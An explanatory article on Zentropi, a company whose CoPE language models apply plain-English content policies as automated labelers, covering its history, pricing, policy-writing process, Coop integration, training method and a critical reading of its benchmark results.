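# Zentropi's platform for writing content policies and turning them into automated labelers

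## What is Zentropi, who is it for, and what does it cost?

Zentropi is a San Francisco public benefit company (a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose) that sells software for labeling online content according to written rules. A customer writes a rule in plain English, tests it against examples and runs it on posts, images or chatbot messages. Dave Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti, who both worked on safety at Facebook, founded the company. The platform has been open to everyone since August 2025 and runs on CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator), Zentropi's own family of language models.

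The product addresses a problem that any large platform faces in applying its content policies, the written rules that define categories such as harassment. Nobody can check every post by hand, so platforms also use classifiers, programs that sort content into categories automatically. A conventional classifier doesn't use the policy text. People mark each post in a large set as breaking the rule or not, and training fits the classifier to the patterns in those marks.

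Suppose a forum bans insults, trains a classifier to detect them, and later decides to permit insults aimed at politicians. Editing the policy takes an afternoon, but the classifier keeps flagging those insults because its training examples still mark them as violations. Someone has to relabel the examples under the new rule and retrain the classifier. The relabeling alone "took weeks or even months", according to Willner (2026) in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*.

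Willner sells the alternative, so he has a reason to emphasize the delay, but outside research supports his basic complaint. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), the company's paper on its model, cites one group of researchers who found that new kinds of data require new rounds of labeling and retraining. It cites another group who noted that platforms often train a separate model for each policy, so a platform with twenty policies may have twenty models that can fall out of date.

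CoPE takes the policy text and the content as input, and outputs 1 if the content matches the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Customers change the rule by editing the policy text. Zentropi uses "labeler" to mean one written policy plus the model that applies it.

Measuring how good a labeler is takes some arithmetic. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments break the policy. The labeler flags 120 comments, and 90 of those break it.

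- Precision is the share of flagged items that really match the policy: 90 / 120 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of matching items that the labeler flags: 90 / 100 = 0.90.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82.

Accuracy would be misleading here, because a labeler that flagged nothing would label 900 of the 1,000 comments correctly. F1 is harder to inflate, since a labeler that flagged everything would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.10 and an F1 of about 0.18.

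### Founders and history

Willner started at Facebook in 2008, resetting users' passwords, and moved to its original team of moderators. He later headed content policy there, then community policy at Airbnb and trust and safety at OpenAI, according to Harvard Law School's notice for a talk he gave, *Automating Content Policy* (2025). Chakrabarti founded and led Facebook's Civic Integrity team, which dealt with elections and other political uses of the site.

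By January 2024 both men were fellows at the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, where they were trying out general-purpose language models as moderators. They put the whole policy into the prompt, added the text to classify, and asked for a category. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) reported that this could work but was brittle. The models did not reliably follow long instructions, and the policies needed careful rewriting to suit them. They acknowledged that the resulting documents could feel "quite onerous to write and maintain". They also judged models like GPT-4 too expensive per decision and too slow for real-time moderation, and predicted a new kind of model that would specialise in interpreting policies.

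Zentropi is a company built more or less on the ideas in that article. CoPE is meant to lower the cost and increase the speed, and the hosted platform is meant to make policies easier to write by helping people draft, test and revise them.

The first model came before the platform. Zentropi's *CoPE-A*, the model card (the page of documentation that accompanies a published model), carries the date 19 December 2024 and already invites a limited number of "pilot partners" to try the model in real deployments. ROOST's *Zentropi CoPE*, on the other hand, gives 20 July 2025 as the release date. The two dates are hard to square unless Zentropi shared the model with partners first and released it more widely later. From there the record is clearer, mostly thanks to the company's blog:

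- At TrustCon 2025, a conference for people who work in trust and safety, Zentropi previewed the platform.
- On 19 August 2025 it opened the platform to everyone, with the post *Zentropi: Build Your Own Content Labeler in Minutes, Not Months*.
- In November 2025 it published seven policies that anyone can copy and adapt, covering harassment, hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content, drugs and toxicity. *Observations on Toxicity*, of 13 November, explains the reasoning behind the last of them.
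- On 26 January 2026 it added image labeling (*Zentropi Now Labels Images*).
- On 19 February 2026 it announced that its labelers work inside Coop, an open-source review tool for moderators (*Zentropi Now Powers Coop*).
- On 10 March 2026 it released an experimental add-on that scores a chatbot's answer while the chatbot is still producing it (*Enabling Streaming Classification*).
- On 27 May 2026 it published the model cards for CoPE-B, the second generation, in a text-only version and a multimodal version that also handles images and video.

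In June 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, tested CoPE-B on its own servers and cleared it for production.

### Who it is for

Zentropi aims at a wider market than social media moderation. In its August 2025 launch post, Zentropi addressed teams that moderate content, align new AI models, deploy chatbots or design feed algorithms. The January 2026 post on images adds marketplaces that screen product photos for prohibited items, companies that check their own marketing material, and AI image generators. It makes sense for image generators to check pictures as well as prompts, because a prompt filter misses cleverly phrased requests and an innocent prompt sometimes produces a picture the company doesn't want to serve.

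A team could also use Zentropi's labels to rank a feed, for example by writing a policy that describes thoughtful replies and sending the resulting labels to the system that orders posts. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the card for the text model, lists feed ranking among the intended uses, along with filtering training data for language models and checking a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Zentropi says the model is not yet optimised for AI agents and works best in US English. The language limit rules out, or at least complicates, its use on many platforms.

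Willner gave a demonstration for AI companies in January 2026, when xAI's chatbot Grok was letting people generate sexualised pictures of real people. He used Zentropi to build a labeler that catches requests to undress someone in a photo, which he said took about an hour. He had not tested it on a second set of examples and expected it to be somewhat less accurate on them. The labeler is public, so an AI company could test it on its own traffic.

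Zentropi is also for teams with nobody on staff who writes policies. According to the launch post, these teams often can't say precisely what they want a classifier to catch, and end up with an off-the-shelf one that imposes its vendor's definitions. ROOST, the organisation behind Coop, similarly says in its announcement of CoPE-B that smaller platforms without safety teams rarely have a library of well-tested policies. CoPE is of little use without a policy, and the seven public policies give these teams a starting point.

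It is harder to tell who uses Zentropi. In its launch post, Zentropi says its "design partners" improved their labelers' accuracy from about 60% to over 90% with the help of the platform's automated suggestions. It doesn't say who these partners are, how many there are, or what data they measured accuracy on. This is weak evidence of demand and even weaker evidence of performance. Both CoPE-B model cards also link to case studies of other organisations, without naming them.

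Wikimedia is the only named user with its own public record of using the models. Its engineers first tried CoPE-A in March 2026, according to *Deploy CoPE-A on LiftWing*, a ticket in Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. They moved to CoPE-B-A4B soon after its release. A second ticket, *Deploy CoPE-B-A4B on LiftWing*, reports that the model handled about 32 requests a second in load tests, with a median response time of about 36 milliseconds, and that the engineers then put it into production. Another Wikimedia team had been using the model to refine its own policies.

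This is good evidence that a serious organisation finds the model worth running. It is weaker evidence for the business, because Wikimedia hosts the free text model itself and there is no sign that it pays for the platform. But the March ticket mentions custom weights (the files that make up a model) "that can be downloaded from Zentropi.ai", so Wikimedia may be using the platform as well as the open release.

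Coop is more a sales channel than a customer, because it makes it easy for moderation teams to add Zentropi's labelers. Each team still needs its own Zentropi account to use them there.

### Editions, prices and access

People can use Zentropi's technology in several ways, some of them free. The API listed in the table lets a customer's own software send content to Zentropi and get a label back.

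| Route | What the user gets | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Community Edition | The hosted platform, with unlimited text labelers | Free |
| API, free tier | Labels for content sent from the user's own software | Free up to an unpublished limit |
| Enterprise Edition or other paid subscription | Image labeling, and model files to run in-house | Price on request |
| CoPE-A download | First-generation text model | Free under an OpenRAIL licence, after the user shares contact details |
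| CoPE-B download, text only | Second-generation text model | Free under the Apache 2.0 licence, no subscription |
| CoPE-B download, multimodal | Second-generation model for text, images and video | Commercial licence, subscribers only |

An OpenRAIL licence lets people use a model freely except for a list of prohibited purposes, while Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence with few conditions.

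Zentropi's paid plans are not clearly defined. In August 2025 the company mentioned an Enterprise Edition, and in a January 2026 post it referred to "subscribers" and "paid customers". *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, the card for its multimodal model, mentions an account's "subscription tier", which suggests more than one level. The card is also a little confusing about free access, because it recommends the API with its "generous free tier" as the fastest way to use the multimodal model but then limits the model to subscribers, even on the API. The January post also limits image labeling to paying customers, so the free tier probably covers only text.

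Zentropi doesn't seem to have published prices for its paid tiers or the limit of its free API tier. Interested companies have to write to Zentropi. The closest it has come to giving a price was in the January post, where it put the cost of running an image labeler at 1% of the cost of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models. It didn't say which frontier model it meant, or whether the 1% is what a customer pays or what the computing costs Zentropi, so the figure is of little use to a buyer.

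Running the text model in-house avoids Zentropi's fees but means paying for hardware. The CoPE-B card advertises "consumer-GPU inference cost" (a GPU is the type of processor that runs such models), but the hardware it lists is a single data-center GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as an A100 or H100. CoPE-B is fast because it uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) at a time, but all of them have to be in memory, where they take up about 52 gigabytes. For the multimodal model, Zentropi recommends an H200, which has 141 gigabytes. CoPE-A is much smaller and fits on a high-end consumer GPU. Wikimedia Phabricator lists its weights at about 17 gigabytes.

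Running the models on your own servers also takes engineering time. Wikimedia's CoPE-A server froze when engineers sent it policies of close to 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so they had to cap the input at 4,096. Their existing serving software didn't support CoPE-B, so they had to build a slower version first and then rebuild it once a newer release of the software was available. An organisation with its own machine-learning engineers can handle this work. The small teams that Zentropi and ROOST also want to serve would mostly be better off with the API.

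A team that labels text can build and test a labeler for free, and if the quoted price is too high, it can use the open model instead. CoPE has no such fallback for images, so a team that labels them should ask for a price before building on the product.

Zentropi doesn't appear to have announced any outside funding, so it's hard to judge how long the company could afford to keep its free tier this generous.

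## How does a team turn a written policy into a working labeler?

Building a labeler on Zentropi mostly means writing a policy, comparing the model's labels with your own, and revising the policy when the labels differ. Publishing the labeler takes one click. The hard parts are deciding exactly what to catch and collecting examples good enough to test the policy on.

### From draft to API

Zentropi demonstrated the process in January 2026 by building a labeler for pictures of cats. The steps are the same for text:

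1. The team writes a policy in plain English or has the platform generate a draft. Zentropi started with a very basic definition of a cat picture.
2. The team uploads a CSV file (a simple table) of examples, each marked 1 if it matches the policy and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The platform runs the labeler on these examples and reports precision, recall and F1.
4. An optimizer, an automated tool for improving the labeler, suggests changes to the criteria. The platform also suggests where the team's own labels may be wrong.
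5. The team publishes a version of the labeler. Its software can then send content to the API, which returns a label of 1 or 0 and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

The cat labeler scored perfectly at step 3, before the optimizer had done anything, so the demonstration can't show how much the optimizer helps. Cats are also a very easy category, because people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows one.

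With a harder policy, the scores help the team find what is wrong with it. Suppose a forum's insult labeler has high recall but low precision. The team finds that many of the false alarms are comments like "that argument is stupid", which nobody meant to ban, so the policy needs an exclusion for criticism of arguments. If recall is lower than precision, the policy probably leaves out some kind of insult or defines insults too narrowly.

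Sometimes the policy is fine and a person labeled the example carelessly, so it makes sense to check the labels too. But correcting them makes the scores harder to trust. Suppose a labeler agrees with the team on 120 of 200 examples, or 60%. If the team follows the platform's suggestions and flips 30 of the 80 disputed labels, accuracy rises to 75% even though the labeler hasn't changed. Those 30 corrections may all be right, but a team in a hurry could accept the model's answers without checking them.

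This is another reason to be cautious about the increase from about 60% to over 90% accuracy that Zentropi reports for its design partners. Without a published study design or dataset, outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from clearer policies and how much from changed labels. The partners may also have measured accuracy on the same examples they gave the optimizer, which would inflate the result. A team can avoid both problems by withholding some examples from the optimizer and having people label them without seeing the model's answers.

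### Writing a policy the model can follow

In its documentation for Coop, ROOST recommends a policy format with four parts. Here they are for an invented policy, for a forum that bans insults but allows them against politicians:

1. Overview: "This policy covers insults aimed at people."
2. Definition of terms: "An insult is a statement that calls a person stupid, ugly, worthless or something similar. A politician is anyone who holds or is running for public office."
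3. Interpretation of language: "Treat misspelled insults as insults. Ignore insults that the author is only quoting."
4. Definition of labels: "Includes insults aimed at other users or at private individuals. Excludes insults aimed at politicians, and harsh criticism of an argument or a piece of work."

Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE on policies in a similar format, with some borderline examples added. The founders' interest in format goes back to their time at Stanford, when Willner and Chakrabarti argued that a prompt's formatting and order could greatly improve how faithfully general-purpose models applied a policy.

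A policy can define more than one label, such as insults and threats, but CoPE only outputs whether at least one applies. A team that wants to know which labels apply has to build a separate labeler for each.

A well-formatted policy still needs specific criteria. Chakrabarti and colleagues contrast a ban on "offensive content about protected groups" with a ban on calls for violence against a specific list of groups, with violence defined in the policy. People disagree about what is offensive, but they can check a post against the list and the definition and will usually reach the same answer. Chakrabarti and colleagues call a policy deterministic if independent readers agree at an F1 of at least 0.9, which you can calculate by treating one reader's labels as the answer key for another's.

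The evidence for a label also has to be in the content itself. Chakrabarti and colleagues avoided criteria about whether a claim is true or what its author intended, because the text alone often isn't enough to determine either. ROOST gives the example of a malicious link, which CoPE can't follow to see where it leads.

A high confidence score isn't evidence that a policy is clear. While installing CoPE-B, Wikimedia's engineers ran a quick technical test with a one-sentence policy against "spam, phishing attempts, or deceptive links", according to Wikimedia Phabricator. CoPE-B output 1 for an obvious prize scam and 0 for a notice about library hours. It also output 0, with a confidence above 0.9999, for a post inviting people to check out the author's new blog. Many forums would call that post spam, and the policy doesn't define spam.

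A team can find unclear wording by paraphrasing the policy and running the same content through both versions. If an item gets different labels, the wording that applies to it is probably ambiguous. Chakrabarti and colleagues did this when they prepared CoPE's training data, revising each policy until the labels from the two versions agreed at an F1 above 0.9.

### The toxicity policy

Zentropi's public policy on toxicity replaces a vague idea with features that people can check. A common industry definition of toxic content is content "likely to make people leave a discussion", so moderators have to predict how strangers will react. One moderator might expect the comment "This is a terrible approach that completely misses the point." to make the recipient feel attacked and leave. Another might see it as ordinary professional criticism, and the definition gives them no way to settle who is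 right.

Zentropi's policy instead covers hostile targeting of people in the conversation. It lists combative language, belittling, personal attacks and condescension, and it excludes legitimate criticism. The comment above seems to fall outside the policy because it attacks an approach rather than a participant, and a moderator who disagrees has to base their argument on the policy's wording. The team can also predict which comments would change label if it extended the policy to insults against absent people.

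Moderators still need some judgment, because a comment that one person finds condescending may seem like a patient explanation to another. The narrower definition also misses some things that probably drive people away, such as contempt for a group whose members are reading but not posting. Zentropi acknowledges that the policy is only its own view of what counts as toxic, and that the labeler will therefore perform differently on existing toxicity datasets. It still considers the common definition a useful goal for policy design. A forum with records of when users leave could test whether they tend to leave after comments that the labeler flags.

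Zentropi calls copying a public policy "forking" it. A debating society that forked the toxicity policy might drop combative language from the list, while a school might add insults against people outside the conversation.

ROOST also hosts "policy packs" from other organisations, including teen safety policies from OpenAI and a policy on terrorist and violent extremist content from the Christchurch Call Foundation. The packs vary in structure, and ROOST advises checking that a pack is compatible with your setup before using it. A team using CoPE might need to rearrange the text into the four-part format. A team that copies a policy still needs labeled examples from its own platform, because a policy that works well on one forum may do badly on another with different slang and habits.

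### A labeler for requests to undress people

Willner's January 2026 labeler for requests to undress or sexualise real people is an example of the process when the harm is clear-cut. He described what he wanted to catch and added real examples from X, and the platform generated a labeler. He had a first solid draft in thirty minutes and spent another thirty refining the edge cases.

Finding the examples took longer than drafting the policy. Willner used a prototype AI agent to find them because he didn't want to be exposed to the requests. His hour therefore seems to cover only the policy work, and a team that had to collect examples by hand would need considerably more time.

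Willner lists several kinds of request that the labeler catches:

- direct requests and single-word commands such as "strip"
- euphemisms, such as asking to "reveal what's hidden"
- hypothetical questions about what someone would look like in certain clothes
- technical instructions, for example to repaint part of a picture or change its style
- requests that combine a change of clothes with changes to the body
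- requests in several languages.

He says the labeler caught some subtle patterns he hadn't specified. It is meant to cover only edits to existing images of real people, so a request for a new picture of a fictional character shouldn't trigger it.

Willner reports that the labeler performs well on the examples from X, but he gives no precision or recall and doesn't say how many harmless requests he used. He had yet to try a second dataset, which should include plenty of harmless requests that resemble the abusive ones, such as "strip the background" or "swap her jacket for a raincoat", so that the test can measure false alarms. The claim about languages needs a separate test, since Zentropi has optimised CoPE only for US English.

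The word "strip" alone also doesn't indicate whether the user has attached a photo or whether the photo shows a real person. A platform that wants the narrow scope Willner describes would probably have to send the labeler that information with the request, or run the labeler only on requests that include a photo.

Willner argues that platforms which allow this abuse have chosen to, because stopping it is no longer technically hard. His experiment suggests that drafting a filter is quick, but it is still unknown how many abusive requests the filter would miss on a live service and how many innocent ones it would block.

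### A teen self-harm policy with four outcomes

Vys, a child safety advisory firm, worked with Zentropi on a policy that was much harder to write, an open-source one for content about self-harm and suicide among teenagers. Vaishnavi J, who runs the firm, introduced it on the Tech Policy Press podcast *Through to Thriving*. Vys' *Part 1*, the first of two articles, describes the work. Zentropi was a partner in the article too, so this isn't an independent account.

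Simply removing everything about suicide could do harm, because some of this content helps people. Vys cites research on the Papageno effect, the finding that stories of hope and recovery can protect against suicide. It therefore set up four zones, each tied to an action by the platform:

- Zone 1: remove the content.
- Zone 2: keep it for people who seek it out directly, with a warning, but leave it out of feeds, search results and recommendations.
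- Zone 3: do the same without the warning.
- Zone 4: allow the content and show it normally.

Vys then wrote one policy for ages 13 to 15 and another for ages 13 to 17, and decided on each category of content separately for each. The table shows three of these decisions. Passive ideation generally means wishing to be dead, and active ideation means thinking about killing oneself.

| Content | Ages 13–15 | Ages 13–17 |
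|---|---|---|
| Education about suicide that follows safe-messaging guidelines | Zone 4 | Zone 4 |
| Passive ideation | Zone 2 | Zone 3 |
| Active ideation | Zone 1 | Zone 2 |

Vys describes the change for active ideation, from Zone 1 to Zone 2, as a jump of two zones, but it is a jump of one. The policy for younger teens also removes posts in which teenagers try to counsel someone in a suicidal crisis, reasoning that they lack the skills to do it safely. Vys says the protective effect of recovery stories is unproven for younger teens, and it accepted that the stricter policy would remove some harmless content. The age bands overlap, so a platform has to decide which policy applies to a 14-year-old.

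To test the policies, Vys built a golden dataset, a set of carefully labeled examples, by having people label more than 1,100 pieces of content under both policies. Vys included extra Zone 1 content because it is rare, and a random sample might have had too little of it to measure recall.

Enriching the test set is sensible, but it makes precision on the test set a poor predictor of precision in use. Suppose a labeler catches 90% of the content it should remove and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. If 300 of 1,100 test items belong in Zone 1, it flags 270 of them and 40 others, for a precision of 0.87. On a platform where 100 of 100,000 posts belong in Zone 1, the same labeler flags 90 of them and 4,995 others, for a precision of about 0.02. A team with an enriched test set should also check a random sample of its live traffic before letting a labeler remove anything automatically.

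Vys leaves putting the policy into operation to the second article. In *Part 1*, it gives no accuracy figures and doesn't explain how four zones fit a model that only answers yes or no. The obvious solution is to use a separate labeler for each of the first three zones and put everything that none of them flags in Zone 4. Two age bands would then need six labelers, and if two of them flagged the same post, the platform could apply the stricter action.

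Dividing a single labeler's confidence scores into four ranges would not reliably sort posts into the right zones, because the scores measure how clearly a post matches the policy. A score near 0.5 means the match is uncertain. An unmistakable case of passive ideation can score close to 1 and still belong in Zone 3.

### Using a labeler in Coop

A platform still has to act on the labels. Its engineers can write software for this, or the team can connect the labeler to Coop, ROOST's open-source review tool. Coop's rules compare scores from outside classifiers, called signals, with thresholds the team sets. Depending on the result, Coop acts on the content automatically or queues it for a human reviewer.

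The setup takes four steps, according to Zentropi. In Coop's settings, the team enters its Zentropi API key and the ID of each labeler version it wants to use. It then creates a rule, picks Zentropi as the signal and selects a labeler version. Finally, it sets a threshold and tries the rule on sample content. Because each rule refers to a particular version, a team that publishes a revised policy presumably has to update the rule too.

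Zentropi returns a label and a confidence score, but Coop expects a single number from 0 to 1 that rises with the likelihood of a violation. The integration converts one into the other. If the label is 1, the score is the confidence. If the label is 0, the score is 1 minus the confidence:

- Label 1 with confidence 0.95 becomes 0.95, very likely a violation.
- Label 1 with confidence 0.60 becomes 0.60, an uncertain case.
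- Label 0 with confidence 0.60 becomes 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, also uncertain.
- Label 0 with confidence 0.95 becomes 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, very likely fine.

Without the conversion, a rule that acts on scores above 0.8 would treat the first and last posts the same way, even though the model gave them opposite labels. Wikimedia's engineers, who run CoPE-B themselves, avoided this problem by having their server return the probability of a violation directly.

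The Coop integration handles only text and cuts off anything longer than 8,000 tokens, so it would miss a violation past that point. The model itself no longer has these limits. ROOST's documentation still names CoPE-A as the integration's model, although ROOST announced Coop 1.0 on 9 June 2026, about two weeks after CoPE-B came out. The documentation may be out of date, but a team should ask which model it is getting before it sets thresholds.

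### Moving to a new model

In the CoPE-B model card, Zentropi lists three changes that users need to make when switching from CoPE-A. One is a different prompt format for the input, which affects only those who run the model themselves.

The second is to reset confidence thresholds. CoPE-B tends to give higher confidence scores than CoPE-A, so a post that matches a policy might get 0.75 from the old model and 0.90 from the new one. A rule that removes posts above 0.8 would start removing that post, even though the rule and the policy hadn't changed. Zentropi recommends choosing new thresholds using a labeled sample of the platform's own traffic.

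The third is to optimize the policies again. CoPE-B can pick up finer distinctions in a policy, and the wording that worked best with CoPE-A may no longer be best. In Zentropi's own tests on sexual content, F1 fell from 0.95 with CoPE-A to 0.81 with the text-only version of CoPE-B. Zentropi says users can fix this by writing a policy that matches their golden dataset well, but it hasn't published a result showing that this works.

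So a policy on Zentropi is partly tuned to one model, even though anyone can read it. Zentropi plans a new release every year, and customers who want to keep up should expect to redo some of the tuning each time. A good golden dataset makes this much easier, because the team can run the old and new labelers on the same examples and see where they differ. Platforms that also give their rules to users or human moderators need to check that each policy they reword to suit the model still means the same as the version people read.

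## How does the model follow a policy, and how accurate is it?

In Zentropi's own tests, CoPE is about as accurate as far larger general-purpose models, and its design makes it much faster than models that write out their reasoning. Nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of its accuracy, so a buyer has to decide how much to trust Zentropi's test set.

### What goes in and what comes out

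CoPE takes a fixed instruction, the policy and the content as input, and outputs a single token, either 1 or 0.

The model is fast mainly because it outputs few tokens, and a language model needs a separate pass through its network for each one. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which can take thousands of tokens per decision, according to Zentropi. The policy comes before the content in the input, so a server can process the policy once and reuse the result for every post. Wikimedia's server runs CoPE-B and reuses results this way, and 95% of the requests in its load test took 100 milliseconds or less, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

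CoPE-B also saves computation through a design called mixture of experts. Each layer of the network has 128 sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through only eight of them.

Before the model outputs a token, it calculates a probability for each possible token. Wikimedia uses the probability of the chosen answer as the confidence score. Ideally, a score of 0.9 would mean the model is right nine times out of ten. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to be overconfident as moderators, but don't report whether CoPE is.

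CoPE answers with a single token and gives no reasons, so a moderator who sees a 1 can't tell which criterion the post met. When Wikimedia's engineers first tried CoPE-A, they wondered whether a model that only answers yes or no was worth pursuing, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. Chakrabarti and colleagues hope to add explanations later.

### Training on contradictions

Zentropi calls its training method contradictory example training and illustrates it with a post in which someone uses a slur that their own group has reclaimed. The correct label is 1 under a policy that bans all slurs and 0 under a policy that permits reclaimed ones. CoPE's training data includes both versions. A model that had learned only that slurs are bad would answer 1 both times and get one wrong, so CoPE has to use the policy text to get both right.

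To produce the contradictions, Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote a moderately strict policy for each of the seven areas that Zentropi's public policies now cover. They then wrote four variations on each, from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also made three to five small edits to each of these five policies, such as dropping one group from a list of protected groups. An area could end up with 15 to 25 policies, all applied to the same posts. Zentropi says CoPE-A's training set had about 60,000 labels.

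The team used this data to fine-tune Google's Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters. CoPE-B is a fine-tuned version of the newer Gemma 4.

Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that a model trained on both a very broad and a very narrow hate speech policy can follow any policy in between. That seems plausible, but it is little evidence that the model can follow policies on topics outside the seven areas, such as counterfeit handbags. Zentropi's published tests use policies that are new to the model, but they only cover those seven areas, which are familiar to it.

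It is also unclear how much the contradictions themselves help. One could test this by training a second model on the same amount of data without contradictions and comparing the two. Zentropi refers readers to the paper for such experiments, but the paper doesn't seem to contain any.

### Where the training labels came from

Labeling the same posts under fifteen or more policies by hand would take far too long, so Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model do most of it. Their method, binocular labeling, automates the paraphrase test for unclear wording:

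1. The team writes a policy and has a language model (Claude 3 Opus) rewrite it in different words with the same meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool running on GPT-4, labels a set of posts under each wording.
3. People review only the posts that got two different labels, and pick the label that follows the original policy more faithfully.
4. The team rewrites the unclear parts of the policy and starts again from step 1. It stops when the F1 between the two sets of labels is above 0.9.
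5. People settle the remaining disagreements, and the labels become training data.

This saves a lot of work, but nobody reviews a post that GPT-4 mislabels the same way under both wordings. Some of these errors are likely, because GPT-4 applies both wordings. Suppose a policy lets people quote slurs in order to report them, and GPT-4 flags the quotes under both wordings. The labels match, so nobody checks them, and CoPE learns the mistake. Checking a random sample of posts with matching labels would show roughly how common these errors are, but Chakrabarti and colleagues don't mention doing this.

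The 0.9 threshold therefore measures how consistent GPT-4 is with itself. Chakrabarti and colleagues define a deterministic policy by how well people agree when they apply it, but they don't report a test in which people independently applied the finished policies.

### The first results

The paper came out in December 2025, but Zentropi had already published the same scores in December 2024, which is why the main competing model is GPT-4o. The table shows F1 scores from that earlier test alongside CoPE-A's scores from Zentropi's May 2026 test.

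| Category | CoPE-A, first test | GPT-4o, first test | CoPE-A, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 0.84 | 0.84 | not reported |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

Ethos is a public hate speech dataset, and the only one in the table that Zentropi didn't label. CoPE-A tied with GPT-4o on it. Two fixed-taxonomy classifiers, which apply built-in definitions of harm, scored almost as high, with Meta's LlamaGuard3-8B at 0.83 and Google's ShieldGemma-9B at 0.82. On Zentropi's own hate speech set, the same two classifiers scored 0.74 and 0.80, against 0.91 for CoPE-A. So CoPE-A's lead over them nearly disappeared when someone else had labeled the data. A result from one dataset isn't conclusive, but it's the best outside evidence there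 is.

Harassment was CoPE-A's worst category, but GPT-4o did far worse on it because it caught only 17% of the harassing posts. Chakrabarti and colleagues couldn't tell whether the labels were inconsistent or the category was just hard. They say they tested all seven areas, but they don't give scores for drugs or violence.

The last column is a reason for caution about all of these numbers, because the choice of test set can evidently change a score by more than the gap between most of the leading models. CoPE-A's F1 was 0.10 lower on hate speech and 0.13 lower on toxicity in the second test. Zentropi had relabeled its test set by then and may have changed the posts or policies too.

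### The May 2026 results

Zentropi published a larger comparison of 18 models and configurations with CoPE-B. The table gives F1 scores for five of them. Gemma 4 is the model that Zentropi trained further to make CoPE-B. The last row is calculated from the published category scores.

| Category | CoPE-B | CoPE-A | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
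| Harassment | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Hate speech | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Self-harm | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Sexual content | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Toxicity | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Violence | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average without toxicity | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

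Zentropi's headline result is that CoPE-B outscored GPT-5.4 by 0.81 to 0.78, but the whole lead comes from toxicity. Across the other six categories the two models are level overall, with GPT-5.4 ahead on three, CoPE-B ahead on violence, and ties on drugs and self-harm. The results support the claim that CoPE-B matched a leading model from the first half of 2026 while using far less computing, but they don't show that it was more accurate in general.

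OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since then, and Zentropi doesn't seem to have compared CoPE with any of them. A newer model could well be more accurate, though a large reasoning model would still be slow and expensive to run on every post.

The comparison with Gemma 4, the model CoPE-B started from, is the best evidence that Zentropi's training has an effect. The training raised the average score by 0.05, with gains of 0.09 or more on self-harm, toxicity and violence. However, CoPE-B does worse than Gemma 4 on drugs and sexual content.

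Sexual content is also where CoPE-B falls furthest behind CoPE-A. Recall rose from 0.93 to 0.98, but precision fell from 0.98 to 0.69, so about three in ten posts CoPE-B flagged were false alarms. The subscribers-only multimodal version did much better, with an F1 of 0.92, and had the best overall average, 0.82. All of its published scores are for text, and Zentropi acknowledges that no public benchmark yet covers its accuracy on images.

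### How small is the test set?

Zentropi doesn't publish the number of examples in each category, but the recall figures suggest how many of them match the policy. If a category has 30 matching posts, recall can only be a multiple of 1/30. All 18 recall figures for drugs fit this pattern after rounding. The figures for toxicity fit 33 matching posts, and those for violence fit 39. For example, ShieldGemma's recall of 0.051 for violence would be 2 out of 39. Larger test sets could produce the same figures, but it would be an odd coincidence if every model's recall also fit these smaller numbers.

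If this inference is right, the scores in these categories are imprecise. CoPE-B's toxicity recall of 0.85 would mean it caught 28 of 33 toxic posts, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.69 to 0.93. One post would change recall by three percentage points. With samples this small, CoPE-B's 0.01 lead over CoPE-A in the overall average would be very weak evidence that it is more accurate.

The gap between CoPE-B and GPT-5.4 on toxicity is too large to be chance. With 33 toxic posts, the published precision figures imply that CoPE-B wrongly flagged about 9 posts and GPT-5.4 nearly 50. Zentropi's policy only covers hostility toward people in the conversation. CoPE is designed to follow such restrictions, while GPT-5.4 may have ignored this one and flagged rudeness in general.

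Another possible explanation is that CoPE may have learned Zentropi's habits in borderline cases, such as how much condescension counts, while GPT-5.4 had only the policy to go on. Zentropi made the test labels with the help of language models, and it made CoPE's training labels in a similar way. Zentropi says no post or policy text appears in both the training and test data. This rules out memorization of the answers, but CoPE could still have learned the labelers' habits. Someone would have to read the disputed posts to find out which explanation is right.

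### Can anyone else check the results?

Zentropi has a reasonable answer to the complaint that it wrote its own test, which is that most public benchmarks don't disclose the rules their labelers followed. If labelers were told only to "label hate speech", a model that disagrees with them may have misread the policy or may have applied a different definition of hate speech. ROOST also says that reliable benchmarks are lacking and that models which accept any policy are especially hard to evaluate. It praises Zentropi's transparency, although it is a partner that promotes the model.

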